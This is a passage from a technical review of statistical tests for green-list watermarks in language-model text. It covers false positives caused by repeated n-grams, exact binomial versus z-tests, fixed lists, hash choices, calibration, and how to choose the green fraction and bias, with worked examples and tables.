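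The bound also flagged more texts than the binomial distribution predicts. At the 1% level it flagged 4 texts, or 0.8% of them (the paper prints 0.5%), when it should have flagged fewer than one. Its rate stayed below the nominal 1% only because the bound is so loose. Since both tests flagged too many texts, the more likely problem is their shared assumption that the count is binomial. Repetitive text, for example, violates that assumption.

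The experiment is therefore evidence against the independence assumption, which both the exact p-value and the z-test depend on. Fernandez and colleagues found the same in a much larger test. Exact p-values brought the false positive rate closer to its nominal value, but the rate was still too high until the researchers also stopped counting repeated n-grams.

### When the binomial test is exact

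Even when no n-grams repeat, lists of fixed size make the colours of tokens that share a list slightly dependent, so the binomial distribution is not exact. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (September 2025) avoids this by drawing each colour separately. The paper covers models that can fill in the tokens of a text in any order, but its detector is an ordinary green-list test. The researchers first chose separate draws for speed, then showed that they also make the binomial test exact, as long as the detector counts each pair of context and token only once.

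The calculation is more complicated when the lists have a fixed size. Suppose m different tokens in the text follow the same context. The number of green tokens among them has a hypergeometric distribution, the same distribution as for m draws without replacement from a vocabulary of γ|V| green tokens and (1−γ)|V| red ones. K is the sum of these numbers over all contexts, so its distribution depends on how the text's tokens are divided among contexts.

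*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* gives no general formula for this sum, because m depends on how people or models write. But a detector can count m for every context in the text it is testing. It could then combine the hypergeometric distributions numerically to get an exact p-value for fixed-size lists as well. If h = 0, there is only one list, so a single hypergeometric distribution is enough once the detector has removed repeated tokens. The paper uses this test for its comparison with a fixed-list watermark.

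The paper does give a formula for a simplified case, in which the pairs in the text are a random sample of all possible pairs. K is then hypergeometric too, and its variance is the binomial variance times (N−T)/(N−1), where N is the number of possible pairs. The researchers simulated texts of 200 tokens with small vocabularies and h = 1. With 15 tokens in the vocabulary, there are only 225 possible pairs, so the factor is 0.11 and the binomial distribution is far too wide. With 50 tokens, there are 2,500 pairs, so the factor is 0.92 and the two distributions nearly coincide.

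For a vocabulary of realistic size, the difference is negligible for the binomial p-value, as it was for the z-score. In the earlier extreme case, where all 200 tokens of the worked example share one list from a vocabulary of 50,000, the exact p-value is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. This error of about 5% is in the cautious direction and much smaller than the factor of 4.6 from the normal approximation.

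The same paper describes an alternative that makes the z-test exact. Each pair of context and token gets a random number from a normal distribution instead of a colour, and the watermark favours tokens with high numbers. A sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so the detector can add up the numbers and use the normal curve to convert the total into a p-value without approximation. In the researchers' experiments, this version was about as easy to detect as ordinary green lists at the same text quality.

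## Repeated text and false positives on natural writing, 2023 to 2026

Exact binomial p-values still assume that the colours of the scored tokens are independent, and repeated text violates that assumption. If the green list depends only on the preceding token and "of the" occurs ten times, "the" has the same colour in all ten. The detector then counts ten green tokens or ten red ones from a single random draw.

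### The variance with repeated n-grams

Keep the text fixed and treat the key as random. Let m be the number of times a particular n-gram occurs in the text, so that the values of m for all the n-grams add up to T. An n-gram that occurs m times adds m to the green count with probability γ and nothing otherwise. This contribution has mean γm and variance m²γ(1−γ), because multiplying a variable by m multiplies its variance by m². Different n-grams have independent colours, so their variances add up:

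Var(K) = γ(1−γ) Σm²

The mean is still γT. If every n-gram occurs once, Σm² equals T and this is the January 2023 formula. Otherwise, the variance is larger by a factor of

Σm²/T = 1 + 2R/T

where R is the number of pairs of positions that hold the same n-gram. A 200-token text with 100 such pairs has twice the usual variance. Lists of fixed size also create the slight negative covariance described earlier, but it is far too small to make up for this.

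Suppose a text with 256 scored tokens contains a long bulleted list, and γ = 0.25. One pair, a line break followed by a bullet, occurs 30 times, and the other 226 pairs occur once each.

1. Σm² is 30² + 226 = 1,126, or 4.4 times T.
2. The standard deviation of K is √(1,126 × 0.1875) = 14.5 instead of 6.9, so z has a standard deviation of 2.1 instead of 1.
3. The text needs at least 92 green tokens for a z-score above 4. The expected number is 64.
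4. The repeated pair is green with probability 0.25 and then supplies 30 of them. The other pairs have to supply 62, when 56.5 are expected, and this happens 22% of the time.
5. If the repeated pair is red, the others have to supply all 92, which practically never happens.

For three keys in four, the pair is red and the z-score is around −1.1. For the fourth, the pair is green and the z-score is around 3.2, with a 0.22 chance of exceeding 4. The overall chance of a z-score above 4 is therefore 0.25 × 0.22, or about 5.5%. The normal approximation gives 0.003% and the exact binomial distribution gives 0.007%, so the exact test is almost as wrong as the z-test.

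Even with the correct variance, the normal approximation gives a probability of 2.8%, about half the true value, because one n-gram dominates the sum and the central limit theorem requires many contributions of similar size.

### A million tests on Wikipedia

Before August 2023, researchers had checked false positive rates on only about 500 unwatermarked texts at a time. Fernandez and colleagues took 100,000 texts from the multilingual Wikipedia, cut each to 256 tokens, and scored them with ten different keys. This gave them a million results for each context width, with γ = 0.25. They compared three versions of the test:

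- **The z-test** flagged far more texts than its p-values predicted. Wider contexts helped because longer n-grams repeat less often, but the researchers estimated that reliable p-values would need a context much wider than eight tokens.
- **The exact binomial test** came closer to the nominal rates, especially for strict thresholds, but still flagged too many texts.
- **The binomial test with each n-gram counted once** matched the nominal rates at every context width they tried except h = 0, where the false positive rate was still slightly too high.

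The uncorrected test can fail badly on ordinary text. An encyclopedia entry about a genus of thrips repeats the same few formatting tokens many times, and with h = 2 its p-value was 10⁻²¹. A p-value that low requires more than half of the entry's 256 tokens to be green, when a quarter would be expected. The smallest p-value among a million valid tests should be around 10⁻⁶.

The researchers tried two ways of ignoring repeats. The first scores a token only if its context is new, and the second scores it only if the combination of context and token is new. If ten different words follow "the", the first rule scores one of them and the second scores all ten, so the second gives the test more power. The second rule also works at h = 0, where the context is always empty and the first rule would score only one token in the whole text. According to Fernandez and colleagues, the January 2023 paper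 had already mentioned the second rule but did not use it in its experiments.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues confirmed the result in an appendix to their revised reliability paper. With h = 1, the uncorrected test had a slightly higher false positive rate than its p-values implied, and counting each pair once removed most of the discrepancy. Without that correction, the z-score threshold they needed stayed above its theoretical value even on long texts. They found a smaller excess than Fernandez and colleagues did, perhaps because Wikipedia contains so many lists.

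Fernandez and colleagues describe their control of false positives in the Wikipedia experiment as close to perfect even below one in a million, but at that rate a million tests should produce only one false positive. At a rate of 10⁻⁵ they should produce ten, so the experiment can check the test only down to roughly that level. The published rates are also averages over ten keys, so one key could perform badly without this being visible in the results.

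### Why counting once is better than correcting the variance

A detector could instead keep every token and divide by the correct standard deviation, √(γ(1−γ)Σm²), but this wastes evidence. In the example with the bulleted list, the repeated pair has 30 times the weight of any other, so the text is only as informative as T²/Σm² = 58 independent tokens. Counting each pair once leaves 227 scored tokens with equal weight, and the chance of a z-score above 4 falls below 0.01%.

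Once repeats are removed, the colours of two tokens depend on each other only if the tokens share a list of fixed size. The theorem in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* shows that the z-score is still approximately normal if, as the text grows, the largest number of different tokens following any one context becomes negligible compared with the square root of the text's effective length.

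The paper argues that natural text is likely to meet this condition, but that is doubtful for h = 1. In a text with 1,000 different pairs, the square root of that number is about 32, and "the" could easily precede 40 different words. The test does not depend on the condition, however, because in a vocabulary of 50,000 the colours of the tokens after one context are almost independent. The proof allows for the worst case, in which they all change colour together.

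A similar condition explains why repeats have to be removed before the test. If they are left in, the normal curve is accurate only when the largest repeat count m is small compared with √Σm². In the bulleted-list example, the largest m is 30 and √Σm² is 34, so even the corrected normal curve was wrong by a factor of two.

### One fixed list for every text

With h = 0, the green list is fixed and every repeated word is a repeated n-gram. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, nevertheless recommend a fixed list because replacing one token doesn't change the colours of the others, so the watermark survives editing better. A fixed list also defeats a trick in which a user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis. With h = 1, deleting them removes the context that determined each word's colour.

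The plain count is especially unreliable with such a list. Consider a text of 1,000 tokens with 50 commas, 45 occurrences of "the", 40 full stops and 865 other tokens, all different. This text is unrealistically varied, yet its Σm² is 6,990, which makes its variance seven times the usual one. With γ = 0.5, all three common tokens are green under one key in eight. This raises the expected green count by 67.5, and a z-score of 4 requires a surplus of 63. Overall, about 8% of keys give this text a z-score above 4.

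Longer texts make this worse because the variance ratio rises with length. Common words occur at a fairly steady rate, so m grows in proportion to T and m² in proportion to T². At 10,000 tokens with the same frequencies, the ratio would be about 62.

Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that takes repetition into account. Write V for Σm²/T and C for the number of times the most common token occurs. For any fixed text and a random list, the following holds with probability at least 1−α:

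z ≤ √(64V ln(9/α) / (1−γ)) + 16C ln(9/α) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

A detector can compute both V and C from the text, so it could in principle set a separate threshold for each text. The paper also gives a case where no useful bound is possible. If a model imitates a football commentator and writes "goal" a hundred thousand times, the tokens are either all green or all red, and the false positive rate is γ.

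The bound's constants are too large for practical use. With γ = 0.5 and α = 1%, the bound for 200 different tokens is about 45, but the highest z-score such a text can reach is 14. Even if no token repeated, a text would need about 1,270 tokens before the bound fell below the highest possible z-score. For the plain count, the researchers used an empirical threshold of 6 and saw no false positives.

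Zhao and colleagues' better solution is a second detector, which removes duplicate tokens before counting. It also lowers the usual threshold from the normal distribution very slightly to allow for the fixed size of the list. They checked this detector on 6,200 unwatermarked texts of varying length, including web pages, answers from Reddit and essays by learners of English. With several random lists, the observed false positive rates were close to the nominal ones.

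Removing duplicates costs some power because fewer tokens remain. For text from a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, both detectors found every unedited watermarked text at a false positive rate of 1%. After ChatGPT had paraphrased the texts, the power was lower without duplicates:

| Texts | All tokens | Each token once |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations of Wikipedia passages | 78.3% | 67.9% |
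| Answers to Reddit questions | 85.4% | 77.3% |

Counting each n-gram only once removes more tokens from the score with a fixed list than with lists that depend on context, because a text has fewer different words than different word pairs. Fernandez and colleagues counted this way and flagged texts at a p-value of 10⁻⁵. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 3, they detected 58% of texts with a fixed list (h = 0) and 77% with one token of context (h = 1). After they replaced 30% of the tokens at random, they detected 20% and 30%, so the fixed list did worse even on edited text, where it is supposed to be more robust. Low context widths also made the model repeat itself more often, which left fewer tokens to score.

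### What counting once cannot fix

Even without repeats inside a text, phrases such as "in the" keep their colour from one document to the next, so a single key can shift the green counts of a whole collection. This probably explains why the Wikipedia experiment still had too many false positives at h = 0. Averaged over truly random keys, counting repeats only once cannot raise the false positive rate above the nominal one, but ten keys are too few to average out the variation between keys. In the earlier test of 100 fixed lists, the worst key flagged 17% of news passages at a nominal 1%. One such key among ten would add 1.7 percentage points to the average.

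The following example shows the size of the effect with h = 1. Suppose every text in a collection has 200 different pairs, 30 of which are common phrases that occur in all of the texts. With γ = 0.25, 7.5 of the common pairs are green on average. About one key in twenty makes at least 12 of them green. With exactly 12:

1. Every text starts with a surplus of 4.5 green tokens, which raises its z-score by 4.5/6.12 = 0.73.
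2. Only the other 170 pairs still vary between texts, so the standard deviation of z in the collection is √(170/200) = 0.92.
3. At a threshold of 2.33, the nominal false positive rate is 1%, but the detector flags about 4.2% of the texts.

With a key that makes only 3 of the common pairs green, it flags about 0.05%.

Pooling texts before removing repeats avoids much of the problem. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* tests whether a model contains a watermark by joining up to 1,000 of its answers into one sequence. It counts each n-gram once across the whole sequence, so "in the" contributes one token instead of one per answer. For a model without the watermark, the evidence for a watermark did not grow with the number of answers. But pooling gives one result for all the answers, so it doesn't help with testing a single essay.

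### The null distribution under one key

The example above also helps interpret the z-scores that Ceppi and Sanchez measured on unwatermarked text. If each distinct n-gram is counted once, z has a variance of 1 over random texts and keys. This is the sum of the average variance between texts under the same key and the variance of the mean across keys. Under a single key, the mean will therefore usually differ from zero, and the standard deviation will typically be slightly below 1. A standard deviation well above 1 suggests that the count still includes repeats.

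The table gives their results for each system. The last column, calculated from the mean and standard deviation, shows the share of texts that would score above 2.33 if the scores were normally distributed. The nominal rate at that threshold is 1%.

| Context and lists | γ | Mean of z | Standard deviation | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, shuffled lists | 0.25 | +0.12 | 0.99 | 1.3% |
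| One token, coin-toss lists | 0.25 | +0.09 | 0.97 | 1.0% |
| One token, shuffled lists | 0.5 | +0.05 | 1.04 | 1.4% |
| One token, coin-toss lists | 0.5 | +0.14 | 1.00 | 1.4% |
| Four tokens and candidate, old hash | 0.25 | −0.52 | 1.16 | 0.7% |
| Four tokens and candidate, new hash | 0.25 | −0.27 | 1.16 | 1.2% |
| Four tokens and candidate, old hash | 0.5 | −0.21 | 1.26 | 2.2% |
| Four tokens and candidate, new hash | 0.5 | −0.10 | 1.14 | 1.7% |

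The wider context fits the theory less well, which is surprising because sequences of five tokens rarely repeat. The likely reason is that only one of the four context tokens affects the colour at any position. As Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe this scheme, the software hashes each context token, keeps only the smallest hash, and combines it with a hash of the candidate token.

If "the" has a very small number, it determines the lists for the next four positions wherever it occurs. A comma two places after "the" then has the same colour as a comma four places after it, whatever words are in between. Such repeats would explain a standard deviation above 1, and a detector that ignores only identical five-token sequences would miss them. To catch them, it has to look for repeats of the pair that determines the colour, which is the context token with the smallest number and the candidate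 token. Ceppi and Sanchez do not state whether they counted repeats only once.

### Was the hash function to blame?

Ceppi and Sanchez blame the old hash function because it looks up tokens in a table with only about a million values, which they argue gives similar colours to similar contexts. The new one calculates a number from a much larger range. To test this, they scored 500 other unwatermarked completions with both systems and with a control that combined coin-toss lists with the old hash. They measured the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution of z and the standard normal one:

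| System | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled lists, old hash | 0.259 | 0.101 |
| Coin-toss lists, old hash | 0.296 | 0.067 |
| Coin-toss lists, new hash | 0.143 | 0.091 |

The new hash was clearly closer to the theory at γ = 0.25, but the control was closer at γ = 0.5. Ceppi and Sanchez used the same key in all their experiments. Changing the hash function recolours every n-gram, just as changing the key does, so one key is not enough to distinguish a better hash from a favourable colouring that arose by chance. In the example with 30 common pairs, the mean of z varies from key to key with a standard deviation of 0.39, so a difference like the one between −0.52 and −0.27 would not be unusual.

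Their measurements of watermarked text give the explanation some independent support. With a very strong bias of δ = 10, the old hash produced much more repetitive text. Its text scored 0.40 on a measure of varied wording, compared with 0.62 for the new hash and about 0.70 without a watermark. An experiment with several dozen keys would show how much of the difference in z-scores also comes from the hash.

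Ceppi and Sanchez conclude that the new hash produces fewer false positives at any fixed threshold, but their own figures imply that the rate rises from 0.7% to 1.2% at γ = 0.25. The old hash's z-scores were further from the standard normal distribution mainly because their mean was too low, which kept false positives down, so the new hash flags more human writing even though it is better calibrated.

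### Comparing the remedies

The four main remedies deal with different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | Repeats within a text | Phrases shared by many texts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider context | Fewer | Fewer | Edits destroy more of the watermark |
| Counting each n-gram once | Removed | Unchanged | Fewer scored tokens |
| Calibrating on human text | Corrected on average | Corrected for similar texts | A large, representative sample |
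| Re-scoring with random keys | Corrected | Unchanged | More computation |

Hashing a wider context is meant to prevent repeated pairs, but it cannot be the only remedy, because lists and boilerplate repeat long sequences. Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared several hash functions after GPT had paraphrased the texts, and found that small context widths were the most robust. At larger widths, a hash that combined all the context tokens lost much of its power, while hashes that used only one of them held up better. But using only one context token brings back the repeated pairs.

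In *LR-DWM*, Raban, Fetaya and Chechik (2026) use human text to calibrate a watermark detector for language models that don't write from left to right. Each token has two green lists, one from each neighbour, and scores +1 if it is on both, 0 if it is on one and −1 if it is on neither. In theory, the variance of this score is 1/2 when each list contains half the vocabulary. They suspected that neighbouring scores might be dependent, so they estimated the variance from human writing instead. They then used 10,000 web texts of 400 tokens to find the threshold that flags 1% of them.

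Raban and colleagues report that the threshold gives an error rate of 1% on this collection, but this is expected because the threshold was set to flag 1% of these same texts. Checking it properly requires new texts. The sample size also limits how strict the threshold can be. A 1% threshold produces about 100 false positives, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth of its value, but a one-in-a-million threshold would probably produce none. Dao and colleagues found that thresholds calibrated on web text can also fail on other kinds of writing.

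Anyone who calibrates a z-score this way should estimate the mean as well as the variance. In the example with 12 green common pairs, the standard deviation is 0.92, so correcting only the variance means dividing by a smaller number, which raises every positive score and increases the false positive rate from 4.2% to 6.3%. Correcting the mean too lowers it to about 1%.

**Re-scoring with random keys.** The detector computes the green count of the suspect text with the real key and then with many random ones. *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* uses this approach. If B is the number of random keys and b of them give a count at least as high as the real key, the p-value is

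p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

This requires no variance formula or normal approximation. The random keys recreate whatever dependence the text's repetitions cause, even if the operator doesn't know which inputs determine the colours. In the example with the bulleted list, a text that just exceeds a z-score of 4 gets the correct p-value of about 5.5%. Counting each n-gram once is still worthwhile, because otherwise the repeated pair outweighs the evidence from the rest of the text.

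With 999 random keys, the lowest possible p-value is 0.1%. A p-value of one in a million takes about a million keys, or 256 million colour checks for a text of 256 tokens. That is feasible for one disputed essay, but screening millions of documents this way would take a lot of computation.

Re-scoring also doesn't solve the problem of common phrases, because under an unlucky key too many unwatermarked texts still have unusually high green-token counts. A provider that uses re-scoring still has to measure how often its own key flags human writing.

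## Choosing the green fraction and the bias, 2023 to 2026

A provider must choose the green fraction γ before marking any text but can adjust the bias δ later. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that calculating the z-score requires γ and the hash function but not δ. One detector can therefore check prose written with one bias and code written with another, but changing γ requires a second test.

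### The best green fraction for a given bias

Suppose that the model spreads its probability evenly over many tokens, so that a watermarked token is green with the ceiling probability μ = e^δγ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ). Subtracting γ and dividing by √(γ(1−γ)) gives the expected z-score per square root of the text's length:

expected z / √T = (e^δ − 1)√(γ(1−γ)) / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ)

The best γ is easier to find with odds. Write r for γ/(1−γ), the odds that an unwatermarked token is green. The expression becomes (e^δ − 1)√r / (1 + e^δr), which is greatest when e^δr = 1. This means

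best γ = 1 / (1 + e^δ), where expected z / √T = sinh(δ/2)

Since the watermark multiplies the odds of green by e^δ, the condition e^δr = 1 means that exactly half of the watermarked tokens are green. Shrinking the green list makes each green token less likely to occur by chance, but below the size that meets this condition, the model produces green tokens too rarely for further shrinking to improve detection.

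The best green fraction γ is 0.12 for a bias of δ = 2 and 0.27 for δ = 1. The maximum is fairly flat. With δ = 2, the expected z-score divided by √T is 1.17 at γ = 0.1, 1.07 at γ = 0.25 and 0.76 at γ = 0.5.

Real text is less open-ended than this, and larger green lists work better when entropy is low. Suppose one token has nearly all the probability and the rest share a small remainder ε. The surplus of green tokens is approximately γ(1−γ)ε(e^δ − e^−δ). Dividing it by √(γ(1−γ)) gives a score that is highest at γ = 0.5 for any bias. The table shows the expected score per √T for several distributions at δ = 2.

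| Next-token distribution | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over thousands of tokens | 1.17 | 1.07 | 0.76 |
| One token at 50%, the rest spread thinly | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Two tokens at 50% each | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| One token at 90%, the rest spread thinly | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| One token at 99%, the rest spread thinly | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.035 |

A detector is most likely to miss low-entropy texts, so a γ chosen for the highest average score may suit them poorly.

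### The first experiments

In January 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared many combinations of the green fraction γ and the bias δ on 200-token texts, with about 500 texts for each combination. They plotted the average z-score against perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, in this case the larger OPT-2.7B. High perplexity is usually taken as a sign of worse writing. A green fraction of 0.1 was Pareto-optimal, meaning no other setting gave a higher z-score without also raising perplexity.

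Their detection rates are less favourable to small lists. These are the shares of watermarked texts that scored above 4:

| Sampling | Bias | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | δ = 1 | 72.9% | 76.7% |
| Random draws | δ = 2 | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Random draws | δ = 5 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Beam search, 8 candidates | δ = 1 | 81.9% | 87.3% |
| Beam search, 8 candidates | δ = 2 | 99.4% | 99.2% |

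For δ = 1 and 200 tokens, the formula for evenly spread token probabilities gives an expected z-score of 7.4 at γ = 0.25 and 6.5 at γ = 0.5, yet the detector caught more texts at γ = 0.5. With random sampling, the difference is 19 texts out of 506, which could be chance. The difference at δ = 2 could also be chance, since the detector missed 3 texts at γ = 0.25 and 8 at γ = 0.5. The gap with beam search is more than five percentage points, which is harder to explain by chance.

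The comparison also slightly favours γ = 0.25. The green count is more skewed at small γ, so a threshold of 4 gives 62 false positives per million texts of this length at γ = 0.25, compared with 25 at γ = 0.5.

### Why a higher average z-score can come with lower power

Power depends on how far the average score is above the threshold, relative to the spread of the scores. The standard deviation within a text, √(μ(1−μ) / (γ(1−γ))), is usually larger when γ is small.

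Take evenly spread text of 50 tokens with δ = 1 and a threshold of 1.645, for a nominal false positive rate of 5%:

- With γ = 0.25, the average score is 3.68 and the standard deviation is 1.15. The average is 1.76 standard deviations above the threshold, for a power of 96.1%.
- With γ = 0.5, the average is only 3.27, but the standard deviation is 0.89. The average is 1.83 standard deviations above the threshold, for a power of 96.6%.

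When the average score is below the threshold, a wider spread instead helps detection by putting more texts above the threshold. Ceppi and Sanchez measured almost the same average score at δ = 1 for both green fractions, 3.21 for γ = 0.25 and 3.19 for γ = 0.5, with standard deviations of 1.44 and 1.26. If the scores are roughly normal, a threshold of 4 catches 29% of the texts at γ = 0.25 and 26% at γ = 0.5, while a threshold of 1.645, which is below both averages, catches fewer at γ = 0.25 (86%) than at γ = 0.5 (89%).

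The z-score also exaggerates the evidence at small γ. When next-token probabilities are evenly spread and δ = 2, a typical 200-token text has 90 green tokens at γ = 0.1 and 142 at γ = 0.25. The z-scores are 16.5 and 15.0, but the exact p-values are about 4 × 10⁻³⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁴², so the text at γ = 0.25 provides much stronger evidence despite its lower z-score.

The relative entropy D between μ and γ, which determines how fast the exact p-value falls with length, is a better guide. At δ = 2 it is 0.41 for γ = 0.1, 0.47 for γ = 0.25 and 0.33 for γ = 0.5. Wang and colleagues derive the γ at which D is highest:

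γ₀ = (δe^δ − e^δ + 1) / (e^δ − 1)²

The best green fraction for exact p-values is 0.21 for δ = 2 and 0.34 for δ = 1. An operator who uses them should therefore choose a somewhat larger green list than the z-score formula gives.

### Measuring the cost to the text

These comparisons hold the bias fixed, but the same bias can do more damage at one green fraction than at another. Ceppi and Sanchez measured perplexity with a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, which gave unwatermarked text a perplexity of about 5.4. With shuffled lists, the watermark had these effects:

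| Bias | Average z, γ = 0.25 | Added perplexity, γ = 0.25 | Average z, γ = 0.5 | Added perplexity, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 1 | 3.21 | 0.25 | 3.19 | 0.31 |
| δ = 2 | 6.93 | 1.34 | 5.80 | 0.98 |
| δ = 5 | 15.54 | 6.91 | 10.26 | 4.01 |

At δ = 2, the smaller list gives a higher score but also adds more perplexity. Linear interpolation between the first two rows for γ = 0.25 gives a score of about 5.7 at an added perplexity of 0.98, practically the same as for γ = 0.5. In these data, the smaller list has a clear advantage only when the watermark is strong enough to double or nearly double the perplexity.

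In *Optimizing Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Wouters (2023) looked for the best trade-off between the expected green count and log-perplexity. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave the token without the watermark. Wouters considered every rule that multiplies the probabilities of all green tokens by one factor and those of all red tokens by another, where both factors may change from position to position.

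Shifting probability from red tokens to green ones changes the average −ln p at a position. Per unit of probability shifted, the change equals the average −ln p of the green tokens minus that of the red ones, weighted by their probabilities. This difference does not rise as more probability is shifted, so the best rule shifts all of it to green at the positions with the smallest difference before changing any others. If the difference is below a set limit, the software draws only from the green list. Otherwise it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

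Wouters tested this rule with OPT-1.3B on 500 news prompts, generating 64 continuations of 30 tokens for each. The rule gave a higher expected green count and greater power than the ordinary constant bias at a given log-perplexity. But the constant bias did better on summaries and translations when Wouters measured quality by word overlap with reference texts.

For this rule, the best γ was usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Wouters defines "best" as giving the highest power without changing the average log-perplexity, and notes that the best γ depends on the false positive rate and the model. A watermark can meet this definition and still change the text considerably. Forcing a green token lowers log-perplexity when the most likely tokens are green, and these decreases can offset the increases from less natural choices elsewhere. In the experiments, the rule also reduced the variety of two- and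 three-token sequences more than most of the other watermarks.

*Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (Journal of the American Statistical Association, January 2026) raises the related objection that the change in log-perplexity can be negative even when the watermark has distorted the model's output. It also criticises the "distortion-free" standard, because probabilities that stay the same on average over keys can still change a great deal under each key.

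The paper measures the watermark's distortion by the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of the watermarked model from the original. This is the average of ln(q/p) over the tokens that the watermarked model writes, where q is a token's probability under the watermarked model and p is its probability under the original. The divergences at successive positions add up to the divergence for the whole text. The paper's optimization problem is to achieve a required average rise in green probability with the least divergence, allowing a different bias for every token at every position.

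A single constant bias produces a given number of green tokens with the least relative entropy. At a position with bias δ, raising the green probability slightly further adds δ times that increase to the relative entropy. If two positions had different biases, lowering the larger one and raising the smaller one could therefore produce the same number of green tokens with less relative entropy. Minimizing log-perplexity instead leads to an all-or-nothing rule, because raising the green probability by a given amount adds a fixed amount of log-perplexity at each position, whereas the relative entropy it adds grows with the bias.

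The constant depends on the prompt and the resulting text, so a provider cannot know it in advance. The paper's algorithm adjusts the bias as the model generates text to keep the rise in green probability at its target. The theorem takes γ as given, so it does not determine how large the green list should be.

### A formula for power

Wang and colleagues (July 2026) choose γ and δ together. They argue that green counts alone are the wrong target and use power instead:

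power ≈ Φ( (√T(μ−γ) − z√(γ(1−γ))) / √(cμ(1−μ)) )

Here z is the detection threshold, and the numerator is the distance between the average score and z. The constant c multiplies the variance of the green count in watermarked text and equals 1 if the colours are independent.

One derivation of a normal distribution without independence assumes that the dependence between token colours fades exponentially with distance, that the colours have the same statistical properties throughout the text, and that their long-run variance is greater than zero. A central limit theorem for such mixing sequences then gives a variance of cTμ(1−μ).

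An operator can estimate c by generating many texts with the same settings and dividing the observed variance of their green counts by Tμ(1−μ). In experiments with γ = 0.2 and δ = 1, c was above 1 and was largest for Wikipedia, smaller for long-form answers to questions and smallest for web text. Wang and colleagues attribute this order to Wikipedia's regular style and stable topics.

They set c to 1 when choosing parameters, because a constant factor in the denominator does not change which γ and δ give the highest power. This holds only if c is the same for all the settings compared, but the results of Ceppi and Sanchez imply that c rises with δ. If all their completions had 200 tokens, c was about 1.7 at δ = 1, 3.2 at δ = 2, and between 8 and 11 at δ = 5. Variation in length inflates these estimates, but probably not enough to explain such a steep rise.

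Wouters had also found that the green count departed further from a binomial distribution as the watermark became stronger, until nearly all tokens were green. Drawing a new random key at every step produced a similar discrepancy, so the pseudorandom lists were not the cause. Wouters attributes the discrepancy to some texts leaving the model more freedom than others. Because these differences between texts affect tokens however far apart they are, an estimate of c that includes them will grow with text length.

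### A fixed distortion budget

The other part of the method is a limit on distortion, again measured by relative entropy. Wang and colleagues estimate it per token as

D = δμ − ln(1 + γ(e^δ − 1))

This distortion equals the relative entropy between μ and γ, the same D that governs the exact p-value. In evenly spread text, the distortion per token is therefore also the rate at which evidence accumulates. If the distortion per token is fixed, the p-value of a typical text falls at about the same rate for every γ, and γ mainly affects how much texts differ from the typical one.

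For each green fraction γ, D rises steadily with the bias δ, so the budget on D determines δ. The operator then only has to find the γ that gives the highest power. Alternatively, the operator can fix the power and look for the smallest budget that achieves it.

With a fixed bias, D first rises and then falls as γ increases, so two green fractions can give the same D. Wang and colleagues compared such pairs for 50 tokens and a 5% false positive rate. The larger γ had more power above a crossover point, which was always below 80% power for biases between 0.5 and 8. They therefore recommend the larger γ for any realistic target power.

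For δ = 1, one such pair is γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.7, both with D ≈ 0.073. The next table also includes two other green fractions, with the bias adjusted to the same budget. It gives the average score and power for 50 tokens of evenly spread text, using the formula with c = 1. The last column assumes that half the tokens are completely predetermined, so the watermark can influence only 25.

| γ | δ | Average z, evenly spread | Power, evenly spread | Power, half predetermined |
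|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 85% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 87% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 88% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 94% | 22% |

At γ = 0.9, the watermark works by nearly eliminating tokens from the small red list. An unwatermarked text of 50 tokens has five red tokens on average, while an evenly spread watermarked text has about 0.5. This difference reliably separates the two even though the average z-score is low. In the last column, the average score is below the threshold for every γ, so the wide spread of scores at γ = 0.1 helps detection.

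### The upper limit on γ

Wang and colleagues start their search just below the largest useful green fraction. Detection is possible only if the highest possible score, √(T(1−γ)/γ), exceeds the threshold z, which requires γ < T/(T + z²). This limit is 0.949 for 50 tokens and a threshold of 1.645, and 0.926 for 200 tokens and a threshold of 4.

Taken literally, their formula can favour banning a small red list outright. Their appendix sets a budget of 0.078 for 50-token texts. If probability is spread evenly over the vocabulary, banning 7.5% of it uses −ln(0.925) ≈ 0.078, the whole budget. The green rate is then 1, the variance is zero and the predicted power is 100%.

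If one token has 99% of the probability, the average distortion rises to about 0.35 per token, more than four times the budget, because the ban hits that token 7.5% of the time. The ban also brings back the hard watermark's problem with near-certain words.

In experiments, the calibrated settings outperformed those found by a grid search. Wang and colleagues used three small models, GPT-2, OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, and saw the same pattern with the larger Gemma-2 9B. In one test on web text, they replaced a tenth of each watermarked text and used a detector that can leave out one continuous block. With the small models, detecting at least 95% of the texts required a measured distortion of 0.07 to 0.08 per token with the calibrated settings, compared with 0.11 to 0.16 with the best grid settings.

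Part of this gain may come from a finer search. The grid included biases of 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10, so at γ = 0.9 the predicted distortion jumps from 0.06 to 0.10. The calibrated method's curves also include weaker settings with γ = 0.1 and 0.2, so it is hard to attribute the whole improvement to large green lists.

### Does the green-rate formula match real text?

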